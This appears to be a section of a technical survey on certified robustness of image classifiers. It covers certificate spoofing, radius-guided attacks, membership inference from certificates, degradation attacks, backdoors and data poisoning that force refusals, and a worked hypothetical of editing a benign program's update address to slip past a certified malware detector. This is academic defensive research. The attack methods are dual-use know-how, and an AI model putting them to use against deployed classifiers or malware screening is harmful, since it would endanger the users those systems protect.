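### Can a certificate separate clean inputs from attacked ones?

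Early work on certification encouraged the idea that certificates reveal attacks. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) presents a check guaranteed to flag every adversarial example in the test set, though it also raises some false alarms. The guarantee covers only changes up to a stated size, a condition that is easy to forget once a system is in use.

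Cullen and colleagues argue that a defender cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has attacked an input, because an attacked input can have a certificate for a wrong label just as a clean input can have one for the right label. They acknowledge that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because these inputs often lie near a boundary, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support.

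The argument proves that a certificate can't settle the question, but a certificate can still be useful evidence, depending on how often clean and attacked inputs receive one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images given to the large CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 are attacked. About 50 of those get a certified wrong label, while about 415 of the 900 clean images get a certified correct one. Attacked images then make up about 11 percent of this certified group, compared with 10 percent of all images, so the certificate gives the defender almost no information about whether an image was attacked. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, by contrast, the average radius was 1.04 for clean images and 0.64 for those from Shadow Attack, so a large radius was some evidence that an image was clean. But GhostCert got larger radii than Shadow Attack from the same kind of classifier, and a defender can't count on an attacker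 using the weaker method.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable, actionable information. Even that absence has limited value, because many clean images have no certificate, including 30 percent of those in the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues.

#### Attackers with a limited budget

Certificates are meant to protect only against small changes, and they do. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker whose budget is within the certified radius cannot change the label. They agree with Zargarbashi and colleagues on the mathematics but disagree on how useful the budget assumption is in practice.

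If a defender accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least r, and the clean input has a certified radius of R, then an attacker who changes the input by less than R + r cannot get a different label accepted. For example, if R and r are both 0.5, an attacker who moves the input by 0.9 can cause a refusal but cannot spoof a certificate that the defender would accept.

This is still too little against GhostCert. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, neither radius can exceed 1.23, so R + r is at most 2.46. For some images, the certificates would rule out a spoof with a budget of 2, but no pair of certificates can rule out a change of 4. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to about 3.8. A defender could add more noise, but this lowers accuracy.

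The reply therefore successfully defends the theorem, but it doesn't help a defender who has no reason to believe that attackers will keep their changes below 2.46. The certificate provides no such reason, because it doesn't depend on how the received input was produced.

### Defences from 2026

Recent defences mostly make protection within a declared budget more useful or reduce the computation it needs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a small change cannot move an input far past a boundary. If an attacker changes the label by altering the input by at most ε, the Lipschitz bound described earlier limits the new label's lead over the runner-up to at most √2 × L × ε. A detector that refuses every input with a lead this small therefore catches every successful attack within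 the budget.

With a network built to have L = 1, this guarantee covers every input. For ordinary networks, the researchers estimate L near each input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every successful attack the researchers tried within the budget, and the proof covered 62 to 82 percent of these attacks. False alarms can be very common. At ε = 0.5, one detector refused 93.6 percent of clean images, and adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2 percent.

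Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attackers who exceed the budget. Spoofing is designed to evade this kind of detector. The attacker aims for the interior of the wrong label's region, where that label scores far above the others.

Some defences limit the area of a change instead of its ℓ2 size. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who may alter a square patch of the image in any way, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign. The method masks different parts of the received image and compares the resulting labels. If one mask hides the patch, the label should return to what it was before the attack and stay the same as further masks are added. The method can then certify the restored label, even though the received image has already been attacked. When a patch 16 pixels wide had changed the label of an ImageNet image, the method restored and certified the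 correct label in 35.1 percent of cases, while an earlier masking method certified none.

A patch of this kind can be very large in ℓ2 distance, so the method covers some changes that randomized smoothing can't. But the patch contains only 256 pixels, so the method doesn't cover GhostCert's usual attack, which combines five regions of more than 300 pixels each, or a faint change spread over several objects.

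Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker who keeps to the budget can still get a certificate for the wrong label by building on a mistake the classifier already makes on the clean image. Their method labelled 81.3 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.4 percent for a smoothing defence. The smoothing defence therefore gives the attacker about ten more images in every hundred to choose from.

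An attacker could also exploit the faster certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues, who replace the many network runs behind each smoothing certificate with a test that needs only one. They tune the test so that the chance of approving a label changed by an attack within the budget is at most 5 percent, averaged over future inputs. This average assumes that the clean inputs resemble the ones used for tuning. An attacker who can choose which input to alter could look for the exceptions and get a wrong label approved without exceeding the budget.

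## Does revealing the certified radius help an attacker?

Knowing an input's certified radius can save an attacker work, because no change within that radius alters the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues used this idea in their Certification Aware Attack, which they introduced in *Exploiting Certified Defences to Attack Randomised Smoothing* (2023) and published in final form as *Et Tu Certifications* (2024). The attack looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that gives an input a different label. Any such change is larger than the certified radius, so the certificate remains true, but knowing the radius helps the attacker find a smaller change, which is harder to detect.

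### The two stages of the attack

In the first stage, the input still has its original label. At each point, the attacker computes the certified radius and the direction in which the gap between the top two labels' vote shares shrinks fastest. A step shorter than the radius can't change the label, so the attacker jumps past the edge of the certified ball by 1 to 10 percent of the radius. If the balls around earlier points extend farther along the path, the attacker jumps past those too.

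The second stage begins once the label has changed and the classifier can certify the new one. The label is also constant within the certified radius of the new point, so the attacker can move almost that far straight back towards the original input without losing the new label. Repeating this step shrinks the total change further.

The earlier classifier on a line predicts A up to 0.3 and B above it. Suppose an attacker starts at −0.3, where the certified radius is 0.6, and wants only to change the predicted label, whatever the true class is. With a margin of 10 percent, the attacker jumps 0.66 to 0.36, where the label is B and the radius is 0.06. Moving back by 90 percent of that radius brings the attacker to 0.306, and repeating the step brings them to 0.3006. The total change is then 0.6006, and no change of 0.6 or less could have worked.

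The search is this quick because the radii are exact. If the defender's method could certify only half the distance to the threshold, each jump would cover 55 percent of the remaining distance, leaving 0.27, then 0.12, then 0.05. The search would never cross the threshold without the attack's minimum step size. With images, the attacker also has to find a good direction, because leaving the certified ball doesn't guarantee a new label. The second stage keeps whichever new label the first stage reached, so it can miss another label that is closer to the original input.

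### Experiments

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0. They compared their attack with four standard ones that don't use radii:

- projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes steps of a fixed size to raise the loss;
- Carlini-Wagner, which minimises the size of the change together with the original label's lead;
- DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear at each step;
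- AutoAttack, which looks for a label change of a preset size (they did not run it on ImageNet).

Each of the three attacks (the new one, PGD and Carlini-Wagner) used the settings found to give the smallest changes to the images while succeeding on more than 90 percent of them. If no setting reached 90 percent, the attack used the one with the highest success rate.

According to the final version, the new attack finds smaller changes 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduces their median size by more than 10 percent. The table compares it with PGD, its closest competitor, and each cell gives the new attack's figure first. "Smallest change" is the share of attacked images on which the method found the smallest change of all the attacks. The last three columns are medians over successful attacks.

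| Dataset and σ | Success rate | Smallest change | Size of change | Excess over certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% / 3% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
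| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

The other attacks needed much larger changes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their median change ranged from 2.44 to 4.00. Only DeepFool was faster than the new attack.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are close enough for a fair comparison, and the new attack's median change is 7 to 15 percent smaller than PGD's. A viewer would hardly notice the difference, because at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the median change spread evenly over an image alters each color value by 3.8 steps out of 255 for the new attack and 4.2 for PGD. The new attack's speed may matter more, since it was 1.7 to 6 times as fast as PGD on these small images and about ten times as fast on ImageNet.

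The ImageNet medians exaggerate the advantage. At σ = 1.0, the new attack failed on 48 percent of images and PGD on only 9 percent. The images on which an attack fails are probably those that need the largest changes, and they drop out of its median. The 63 percent for smallest changes must also leave out many failures, because an attack that succeeds on 52 percent of images can't have the smallest change on 63 percent of the images that PGD broke. (The paper's text gives this figure as 54 percent.)

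The advantage also depends on how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large radii, both attacks always succeeded at σ = 0.25, with a median change of 0.83 for the new attack and 1.03 for PGD. At σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeded on 59 percent of images and PGD on 98 percent. Cullen and colleagues also report an advantage on an MNIST network certified with interval bounds, but they did not fully tune either attack.

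These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of knowing the radius. An attacker can also step back toward the original input without it, by checking the label halfway between the original and altered inputs and keeping the half of the path where the label changes. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The researchers did not test PGD followed by this search, so some of the gain may come from stepping back rather than from knowing the radius.

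The second stage also brings the input so close to the boundary that its own certified radius is almost zero. A defender who certifies received inputs would reject it. An attacker who wants a certificate for the new label has to stop earlier, at 0.5 in the example if the defender requires a radius of 0.2.

### What changes if the defender withholds the radius

The attackers in these experiments computed each certified radius themselves. The attack requires the network's gradients, its class scores and the noise level σ. Withholding the radius from an attacker with this access does not reduce the measured gain.

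An attacker who can only send inputs to a service and read its answers can still calculate the radius from the smoothing formula if the answers include vote shares. A guess at σ may be enough, because the radius is proportional to it. In one test, overestimating σ by 50% led to smaller changes to the input under some conditions. For a classifier certified with a Lipschitz bound, an attacker needs only the scores and the constant L to calculate the radius.

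Withholding the radius therefore matters only if the service also withholds the vote shares and returns just the label. Cullen and colleagues recommend this but did not test how well it works. They expect it to make attacks harder but not impossible, since an attacker can train a substitute network on the service's answers and attack the substitute. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such substitutes using only the labels from a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. More noise made the substitutes less accurate, but it also made the classifier less accurate, so smoothing itself gave little protection against copying.

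Radii can also help attackers against models that nobody has certified, because attackers can compute the radii themselves. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) attacks networks that give every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "tree". The attacker uses randomized smoothing to compute a radius for each pixel, then gives pixels with small radii more weight in the attack's loss, because their labels are easier to change. In some tests, this reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by 50 percent more than ordinary PGD did. A second version of the attack needs only the confidence scores that a service returns.

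### The cost of confidentiality

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues advise showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also call for open and transparent software that outsiders can audit, and for more help for users in understanding what a radius means. These aims are hard to combine. Auditors could inspect stored certificates under a confidentiality agreement, but ordinary users who receive only a label can't tell when a certificate is missing, and Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal.

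A service that refuses inputs with small certified radii also can't keep the radius completely secret, because each answer or refusal reveals whether the radius met the service's minimum.

Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. The certified radius is a poor secret because anyone with the model can recompute it. There is a better case for hiding vote shares, but it has little to do with certification, because many attacks on ordinary classifiers also use scores. Withholding only the radius to defend against altered inputs seems to hurt users more than attackers.

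### What a certificate reveals about the training data

Privacy is a separate reason to restrict access to certificates. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could reveal, for instance, that someone was a patient at the hospital that supplied the data. Robust training keeps the predicted label constant around training items but may not do so around new items, and the attacker can look for this difference.

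Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier's output to guess which images a network was trained on. For each image, they computed the lowest confidence in the correct label that the bounds allow anywhere in the ball around that image, and guessed that images with high values were training images. On Yale Face, a collection of 2,414 photographs of 38 people, they guessed correctly 76 percent of the time for a network trained with interval bounds. The best result for an undefended network was 56 percent, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

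Revealing only whether each label was certified, and not the exact radius, would have leaked about as much. The network's label was correct and certified at 8/255 for 89.6 percent of training images but only 36.8 percent of test images. With equal numbers of both, an attacker who guessed "training image" whenever the correct label was certified, and "test image" otherwise, would be right about 76 percent of the time.

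The leak depends on how closely the network fits its training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, guesses about the certified networks were right 50 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for an undefended network. These certified networks fitted their training images poorly, so they treated training images and new images much the same. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 survey, describes greater leakage as a general drawback of robustness, including for certified defences, which is too broad given these results.

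Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, trained six networks on each of four image collections and used randomized smoothing to compare the average certified radii of training images and other images. The average was larger for training images in 23 of the 24 cases, although some gaps were tiny. For the CIFAR-10 network that overfitted most, the average radius was 0.181 for training images and 0.091 for others.

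Li and Zhang used these radii to explain the leak, but their attack needs only labels. The attacker alters an image until its label changes, measures the size of the alteration, and guesses that images needing large alterations were in the training data. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the average alteration was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for others. The attack's performance levelled off after about 2,500 queries per image. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) relies on the same link between robustness and membership. Withholding certificates therefore makes this kind of attack slower and more conspicuous, but doesn't prevent it.

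### What a constant label hides about the input

A constant label can also protect privacy. Suppose an observer sees the label a health service's classifier gives a patient but not the patient's record. If the label is constant within radius R of the record, the observer can't tell from the label which record within that radius produced it. Jin and colleagues call this Robust Privacy. They prove that if a certificate has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an observer who must choose between two records within the radius is right at most 50.5 percent of the time. If the observer knows everything in the record except one number, such as age, every value within R of the true one remains possible.

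This was tested on 100,000 insurance records, with a classifier that flags high-risk patients. The attacker knew everything about a flagged patient except age and queried the classifier to see which ages up to 60 would produce the same label. Without smoothing, the median range of possible ages was 23.5 years. With the strongest smoothing, it was 30.0 years, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 84 percent.

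The effect was larger against model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to reconstruct a typical face of a person in the training data. Smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 73 to 4 percent at the highest noise level. With less noise, the success rate was 21 percent and the classifier kept 98.4 percent accuracy. In these runs, the service returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify one, so the results measure the effect of smoothing but don't test the guarantee a certified radius provides.

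Robust Privacy doesn't require correct labels, so a classifier that answers "cat" to everything satisfies it by revealing nothing about its inputs. The guarantee assumes that the observer sees only the label, so publishing the radius can cancel it. For example, if the threshold is 0.3, an observer who sees only the label A learns that the input is at most 0.3, but one who also sees a radius of 0.6 can work out that the input is exactly −0.3.

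## Can an attacker force a certified classifier to refuse good inputs?

A defender who certifies received inputs uses a label only if the classifier predicts that same label everywhere within a required radius of the input. In a degradation attack, an attacker can make this check fail without changing the label, by moving the input close enough to a boundary between two labels. The system then refuses an input that it would have labelled correctly.

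### How large a change forces a refusal

Suppose a clean input x has certified radius R, the attacker can move it by at most ε, and the system requires radius r at the received input x̃. Every point within r of x̃ is then within ε + r of x. If

R ≥ ε + r,

the label is constant throughout the ball that the system checks, and the attacker can't cause a refusal. To be sure that x̃ has the same label as its original, the defender must set r to at least ε, and with r = ε the condition becomes R ≥ 2ε.

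The system also has to find the proof for x̃, which the common methods can do. With interval bounds, the box around x̃ lies inside the larger box around x, so its intervals are no wider. The radius from a global Lipschitz bound falls by at most the distance the input moves, as does the radius from randomized smoothing, apart from sampling error.

Suppose a smoothed classifier has σ = 0.5, and ε and r are both 0.5. A clean image whose correct label wins 95 percent of the votes has a radius of 0.82, so the system accepts it. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can cut that vote share to as little as 74 percent. The correct label still wins, but the radius falls to 0.32 and the system refuses the image. If the clean vote share is 99 percent, the same attack leaves at least 91 percent of the votes and a radius of 0.66, so the system still accepts the image. With these settings, a clean image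 needs 84.1 percent of the votes to pass the check, but 97.7 percent to guarantee that it still passes after an attack.

Many real images could fall between these two limits. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy 12 percentage points lower at radius 1.0 than at 0.5. With ε = 0.5, roughly 12 in every 100 photographs would therefore keep their correct label under any attack, but an attacker might still make the classifier refuse them.

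The condition also requires more space between classes, because two clean inputs with different labels must be more than 4ε apart if both have a certified radius of 2ε. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 54/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance. That is enough for ε = 8/255, which requires 32/255, but not for ε = 16/255, which requires 64/255. On MNIST, protection at ε = 0.4 would require a certified radius of 0.8, and no classifier can have a radius of even 0.5 at images of two different classes. A defender who certified received digits at 0.4 could therefore protect at most one class against forced refusals.

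### Why an exact check doesn't solve the problem

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an incomplete certifier can reject an input even if the label is constant throughout the ball. A complete certifier never does this, so it might seem to stop degradation attacks.

In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue, with examples and experiments, that any defence that checks for a constant label around the received input is over-cautious, even if the check is exact. Such a defence refuses inputs whose label matches that of every valid input within ε. They also demonstrated the attack on leading certified defences. In *Research Statement*, an overview of his own work, Mangal says that these attacks can "drastically reduce model utility".

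The earlier example on a line shows why an exact certifier doesn't help. The clean inputs are still at −0.3 and 0.9, but the classifier now has the correct threshold, 0. With ε = 0.5, an attacker moves the class B input from 0.9 to 0.4. The classifier still correctly answers B, but the system has to check every point from −0.1 to 0.9. The correct label between −0.1 and 0 is A, so even an exact certifier refuses. The system could safely have answered B, because the only clean input within 0.5 of 0.4 is the one at 0.9.

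To avoid such refusals, the defender would need to know which points in the ball are valid inputs, and nobody knows this for photographs. The refusals also don't prevent any harm when the original has a radius between ε and 2ε, because no attack within ε could have changed its label. The check is useful for originals with radii smaller than ε, but the defender can't tell from x̃ whether the original was one of these.

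Mangal describes a later design that combines fast approximate certifiers with an exact one. This removes the refusals caused by imprecision but not the one in the example. Exact certification is also very slow, so an attacker may be able to target it by looking for inputs that the fast certifiers can't settle.

With unlimited computing time, a defender could turn some refusals back into labels. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a defender can turn a detector robust to changes of size ε into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the received input for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. If the attacker moved the input by at most ε/2, the search can find the clean original, provided the detector accepts it. Any other point it finds is within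 ε of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled points.

This search isn't practical for images. Tramèr used the proof to test published claims about detectors, and found that the claims for 12 of 14 detectors would imply the existence of classifiers far more robust than the best then known. Refusing attacked inputs is therefore not an easy substitute for classifying them robustly.

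### What happens after a refusal

The damage from a refusal depends on the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the classifier gives no label. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) divides fallbacks into two groups. The first group, which includes simpler models and hand-written rules, always gives an answer, but a worse one. The second group, which includes human reviewers and slower certifiers, keeps the quality of the answers but costs more or delays the result. A system that takes no action, like a login service that denies access, also belongs to the second group.

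If the system refuses a share a of its inputs, its average usefulness and cost are

usefulness = (1 − a) × model + a × fallback,

cost = model + a × fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a human takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. If a human also costs a thousand times as much per input, increasing the refusal rate from 5 to 95 percent raises the average cost per input from 51 to 951 times that of running the model.

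In one proposed scenario, an attacker puts inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs, and every self-driving car that passes has to hand control to its driver. In another, an app store scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker hides a piece of code in a widely used library, and the resulting refusals overwhelm the reviewers and delay harmless updates.

The system's fallback after a refusal can also give the attacker the same result as a changed label. Zhang and colleagues mention a platform that screens uploaded images for banned content. If the platform publishes images that its classifier refuses to label, someone can get a banned image published by causing a refusal. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this, because they define the attacker's goal as changing the label and count every refusal of a changed label as a successful defence.

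Even an automatic fallback can require a lot of computation. One version of Zargarbashi and colleagues' fast certificate runs full randomized smoothing whenever the quick test rejects an image. On ImageNet, this version takes an average of 779 network runs per image, compared with 1,950 for smoothing alone. An attacker who made every image fail the quick test would raise the average to 1,951, eliminating the reduction in computation.

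### Backdoors that trigger refusals

A degradation attack needs only a small change to an input, but it works only on inputs with a limited clean radius. Lorenz and colleagues designed two attacks without this limit. Both use backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a network during training and later activates with a trigger. In their experiments, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of an image.

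In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. The training loss has three parts. The first two train the network to be accurate and certifiably robust on ordinary images, so it passes the victim's tests. The third applies to images with the trigger and measures how far the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of any other label. It falls to zero once the certificate fails.

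In the indirect attack, the victim trains the network, and the attacker only adds images to the training data, one for every 100 clean images. The added images have the trigger and random labels. The network can't learn a stable label for images with the trigger, so the top label's lead should be too small to certify.

The table shows the share of test images for which the certifier could prove a constant label, whether or not the label was correct. GTSRB contains images of 43 types of German traffic signs.

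| Attack and training method | ℓ∞ radius | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | 0.02 | 97.1% | 14.6% |
| MNIST, direct, also trained to label triggered images correctly | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, indirect, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, indirect, adversarial training | 0.02 | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| MNIST, indirect, CROWN-IBP | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
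| MNIST, indirect, CROWN-IBP | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB, indirect, CROWN-IBP | 0.01 | 73.5% | 32.2% |

The second row is the clearest case of refusing good inputs. Those networks labelled 98.6 percent of the triggered digits correctly, but the certifier could not certify any of them at radius 0.05. In the other rows, the trigger also greatly reduced accuracy. After the indirect attack on MNIST, average accuracy on triggered digits was between 9 and 31 percent, depending on the training method. It was right to refuse most of these images, although a network trained without the attack would have classified them easily.

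The result in the sixth row may be worse for the defender than a refusal, because most of the certificates were probably for wrong labels. The certifier approved 93.6 percent of the triggered digits, but the CROWN-IBP networks' average accuracy on such digits was only 8.8 percent, about what random guessing would give. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training on worst-case bounds at large radii can make a network output a constant, arbitrary label.

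The largest drop from poisoned data was about 85 percentage points, in a separate test with ordinary training. In that test, poisoning 0.5 percent of the data reduced the certified share from 88.3 to 8.9 percent. The paper's summary attributes a drop of up to 95 points to poisoning 1 percent of the data, but that figure comes from the direct attack in the second row. The final version of the study is *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023).

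A clean radius of 2ε gives no protection here, because the white square changes some pixels by almost the full brightness range. Standard backdoor defences also helped little. One defence removed the 75 percent of units in one layer that were least active on ordinary images. This raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6 to 38.0 percent, still far below the 90.8 percent for ordinary digits. Two programs that search for backdoors found nothing because they look for a trigger that pushes images towards one particular label.

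Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. They also ask for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a refusal. The 2ε condition provides one for degradation attacks. An attacker limited to ε can't force a refusal on clean test items with a certified radius of at least 2ε, so the attack can succeed on at most the remaining items. Nobody has a comparable guarantee against backdoors.

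### Choosing the required radius

A defender can make certificate spoofing harder by requiring a larger radius r for received inputs, but this makes refusals easier to cause. An attacker needs a change of at least R + r to spoof a certificate, but a change slightly larger than R − r may be enough to force a refusal. The limits below are for the image with a 99 percent vote share, which has an R of 1.16.

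| Required radius r | Largest change that can't force a refusal | Smallest change that might spoof a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 2.16 |

This trade-off works poorly against attackers who can make large changes. Against the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, a strict radius would reject more clean CIFAR-10 images than spoofed ones. GhostCert exceeds all the limits in the table with a change of 4, although the classifier abstained on some of its attempts.

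A strict radius helps against invariance attacks that leave the altered input near the classifier's boundary, such as the grey strokes that a rounding classifier deletes. It doesn't help if the classifier relies on a feature that the attacker leaves unchanged, as in the two-class model. The defender also can't use the check to tell an invariance attack from a degradation attack, since both produce an input with a small radius. An attacker can therefore make an input whose label is correct lose its certificate, even though Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the one reliable signal.

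The other remedy is to train for larger certified radii on clean inputs, but on CIFAR-10 this made the CROWN-IBP networks less accurate. Larger certified balls are also more likely to contain inputs from another true class. The certified radius R must be at least 2ε to rule out forced refusals, but no larger than ε*(x), the distance at which the true class changes, to avoid a guaranteed error. Both are possible only if ε*(x) is at least 2ε. The true class seems to change within 8/255 for roughly 280 CIFAR-10 test images, so at any ε above 4/255, a classifier can't rule out forced refusals on these images without being wrong somewhere in the certified ball.

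Recent work on abstention mostly does not guarantee a limit on forced refusals. Zargarbashi and colleagues limit how often their system approves a changed label, but they count abstention as an acceptable outcome of any attack. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes a system that refuses an input if the network's internal representation of it is too far from those of training examples with the same label. The paper proves that if an attacker alters a training item by no more than a stated size and changes its label, the system refuses it with a chosen probability. The theorem does not limit refusals of altered items that keep the right label.

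Refusals can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Jin and colleagues made their smoothed classifier answer every query when they tested it against model inversion and copying, because those attacks might otherwise have failed only because they received no answers. When they measured certified radii, they counted every uncertified query as an abstention, since leaving them out would have overstated the guarantee. A test of resistance to degradation attacks would also have to count a refusal as a failure whenever the clean input would have received a correct, certified label.

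## What has to be true for these attacks to matter in practice?

The four attacks differ in what the attacker must know and how far the input must move. In the table, R is the certified radius of the clean input, and r is the radius the defender requires of a received input.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Size of the change | True label | What remains true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | What would give the input another true label; nothing about the network if a clean-input certificate covers the change | At least ε*(x) | Changes | The label is constant within R of the clean input |
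| Certificate spoofing | The network's parameters and noise level, in the published tests | At least R + r | Stays the same | The wrong label is constant within its own radius |
| Radius-guided search | Gradients, class scores and noise level | More than R | Stays the same | No change within R alters the label |
| Forced refusal | The direction of a nearby boundary, or enough control over training to plant a backdoor | More than R − r, or only the trigger if there is a backdoor | Stays the same | The label is constant within R, but the refused input has no certificate |

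Only an invariance attack can make a classifier wrong about an altered test item inside the certified ball, so its assumptions need the closest look. Spoofing and radius-guided search need changes that the clean input's certificate doesn't cover, and a forced refusal doesn't produce a wrong label.

### What an invariance attack assumes

An invariance attack on a certified classifier is worth an attacker's time only if four things hold:

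- people, or some other standard, agree on the true label of the altered input;
- a change within the certified radius can lead to another class;
- the attacker can start from an input that already has the label they want;
- the attacker gains when the content changes and the label doesn't.

The MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues support the first two conditions, but they didn't have to establish who would benefit from changing a digit. In practice, an attacker chooses the starting input and needs a motive for changing it.

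Attackers often have no motive to change what an input really is while keeping the classifier's prediction the same. Suppose someone repaints a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a car's classifier still labels it "stop". The car stops where it no longer has to, which gains the attacker little. The motive is much clearer in screening, where a classifier such as a malware detector or a filter for harmful prompts decides whether something may pass to a person or machine that will act on its actual content.

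### Malware detection

A malware detector labels a program file "malicious" or "benign". *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector with certificates for edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. The method, a form of randomized smoothing, makes several thousand copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with a probability of, for example, 99.5 percent, classifies what is left of each copy and takes a vote.

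The proof is short. Suppose someone edits r bytes. In a share 0.995^r of the copies, the deletions remove every edited byte, and what is left could equally have come from the original file. If the winning label had a share μ of the votes on the original, it therefore keeps at least

μ − 1 + 0.995^r

after the edit. With a unanimous vote, this stays above one half for up to 138 edits. The median certified radius on the test files was 137 bytes, which is the most that 4,000 votes can certify.

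At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy was 91 percent on a test set of 6,905 malicious and 6,999 benign files. Even if every malicious file counted towards that figure, at least 82 percent of the benign files must have had a certified "benign" label.

A harmful program could lie within 128 bytes of one of these files. The certified ball around a 10 KB file contains more than 10^606 files. Most of them presumably wouldn't run, so they belong to neither class. But suppose a benign program updates itself from a fixed web address. An attacker could replace that address with one they control by editing perhaps 60 bytes, and the program would then install whatever the attacker puts there. If the original vote was unanimous, the detector is certain to label the new file "benign".

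Certifying the received file would probably not help either. In 74 percent of the copies, none of the 60 edited bytes remain, so by the formula the altered file keeps at least 74 percent of the votes and a certified radius of at least 54 bytes. In most of the other copies only one edited byte remains, so the actual vote may barely change. A strict check could catch the grey strokes on MNIST, but this detector is designed to ignore short edits.

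Huang and colleagues also report that 83 percent of matches with an industry set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, which they use to show how easily attackers can evade such rules. The finding also suggests that the bytes that identify a file as malware often fit inside the certified radius, although a rule may match a harmless fragment of the harmful code.

They do consider that a certified ball may contain files of the other class. Around a malicious file, they write, this "poses no problem", because overestimating what attackers can do only makes the certificate stronger than necessary. This is reasonable for a certified "malicious" label, where the error is a false alarm about a file that few people will ever send. But if the certified label is "benign", the ball may contain malicious files, which the classifier will also label benign. The same paper gives an example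 of this problem in text. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a certificate with a radius of one word forces the classifier to mislabel one of them.

The paper also argues that robustness matters less for benign files because attackers have little reason to get them misclassified. That is true of sensitivity attacks, but an invariance attacker wants the benign label to stay the same. The argument still leads to a useful adjustment. By changing the voting threshold, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By their formula, this leaves benign files a radius of at most 11 bytes, which is too small for the address in the example.

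The true label of a file is less settled than that of an MNIST digit. For one of their two datasets, the researchers labeled a file malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and they excluded everything in between. An altered updater that five products flag would have no true label under this rule, so it wouldn't meet the definition of an invariance attack, even though it could still do damage.

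This case is inferred from the certificate and has not been demonstrated as an attack. Huang and colleagues' attack experiments all start from malware and try to get it labelled "benign". An attacker would also have to get people to run the altered program, and if the original publisher had signed it digitally, the edit would invalidate the signature.

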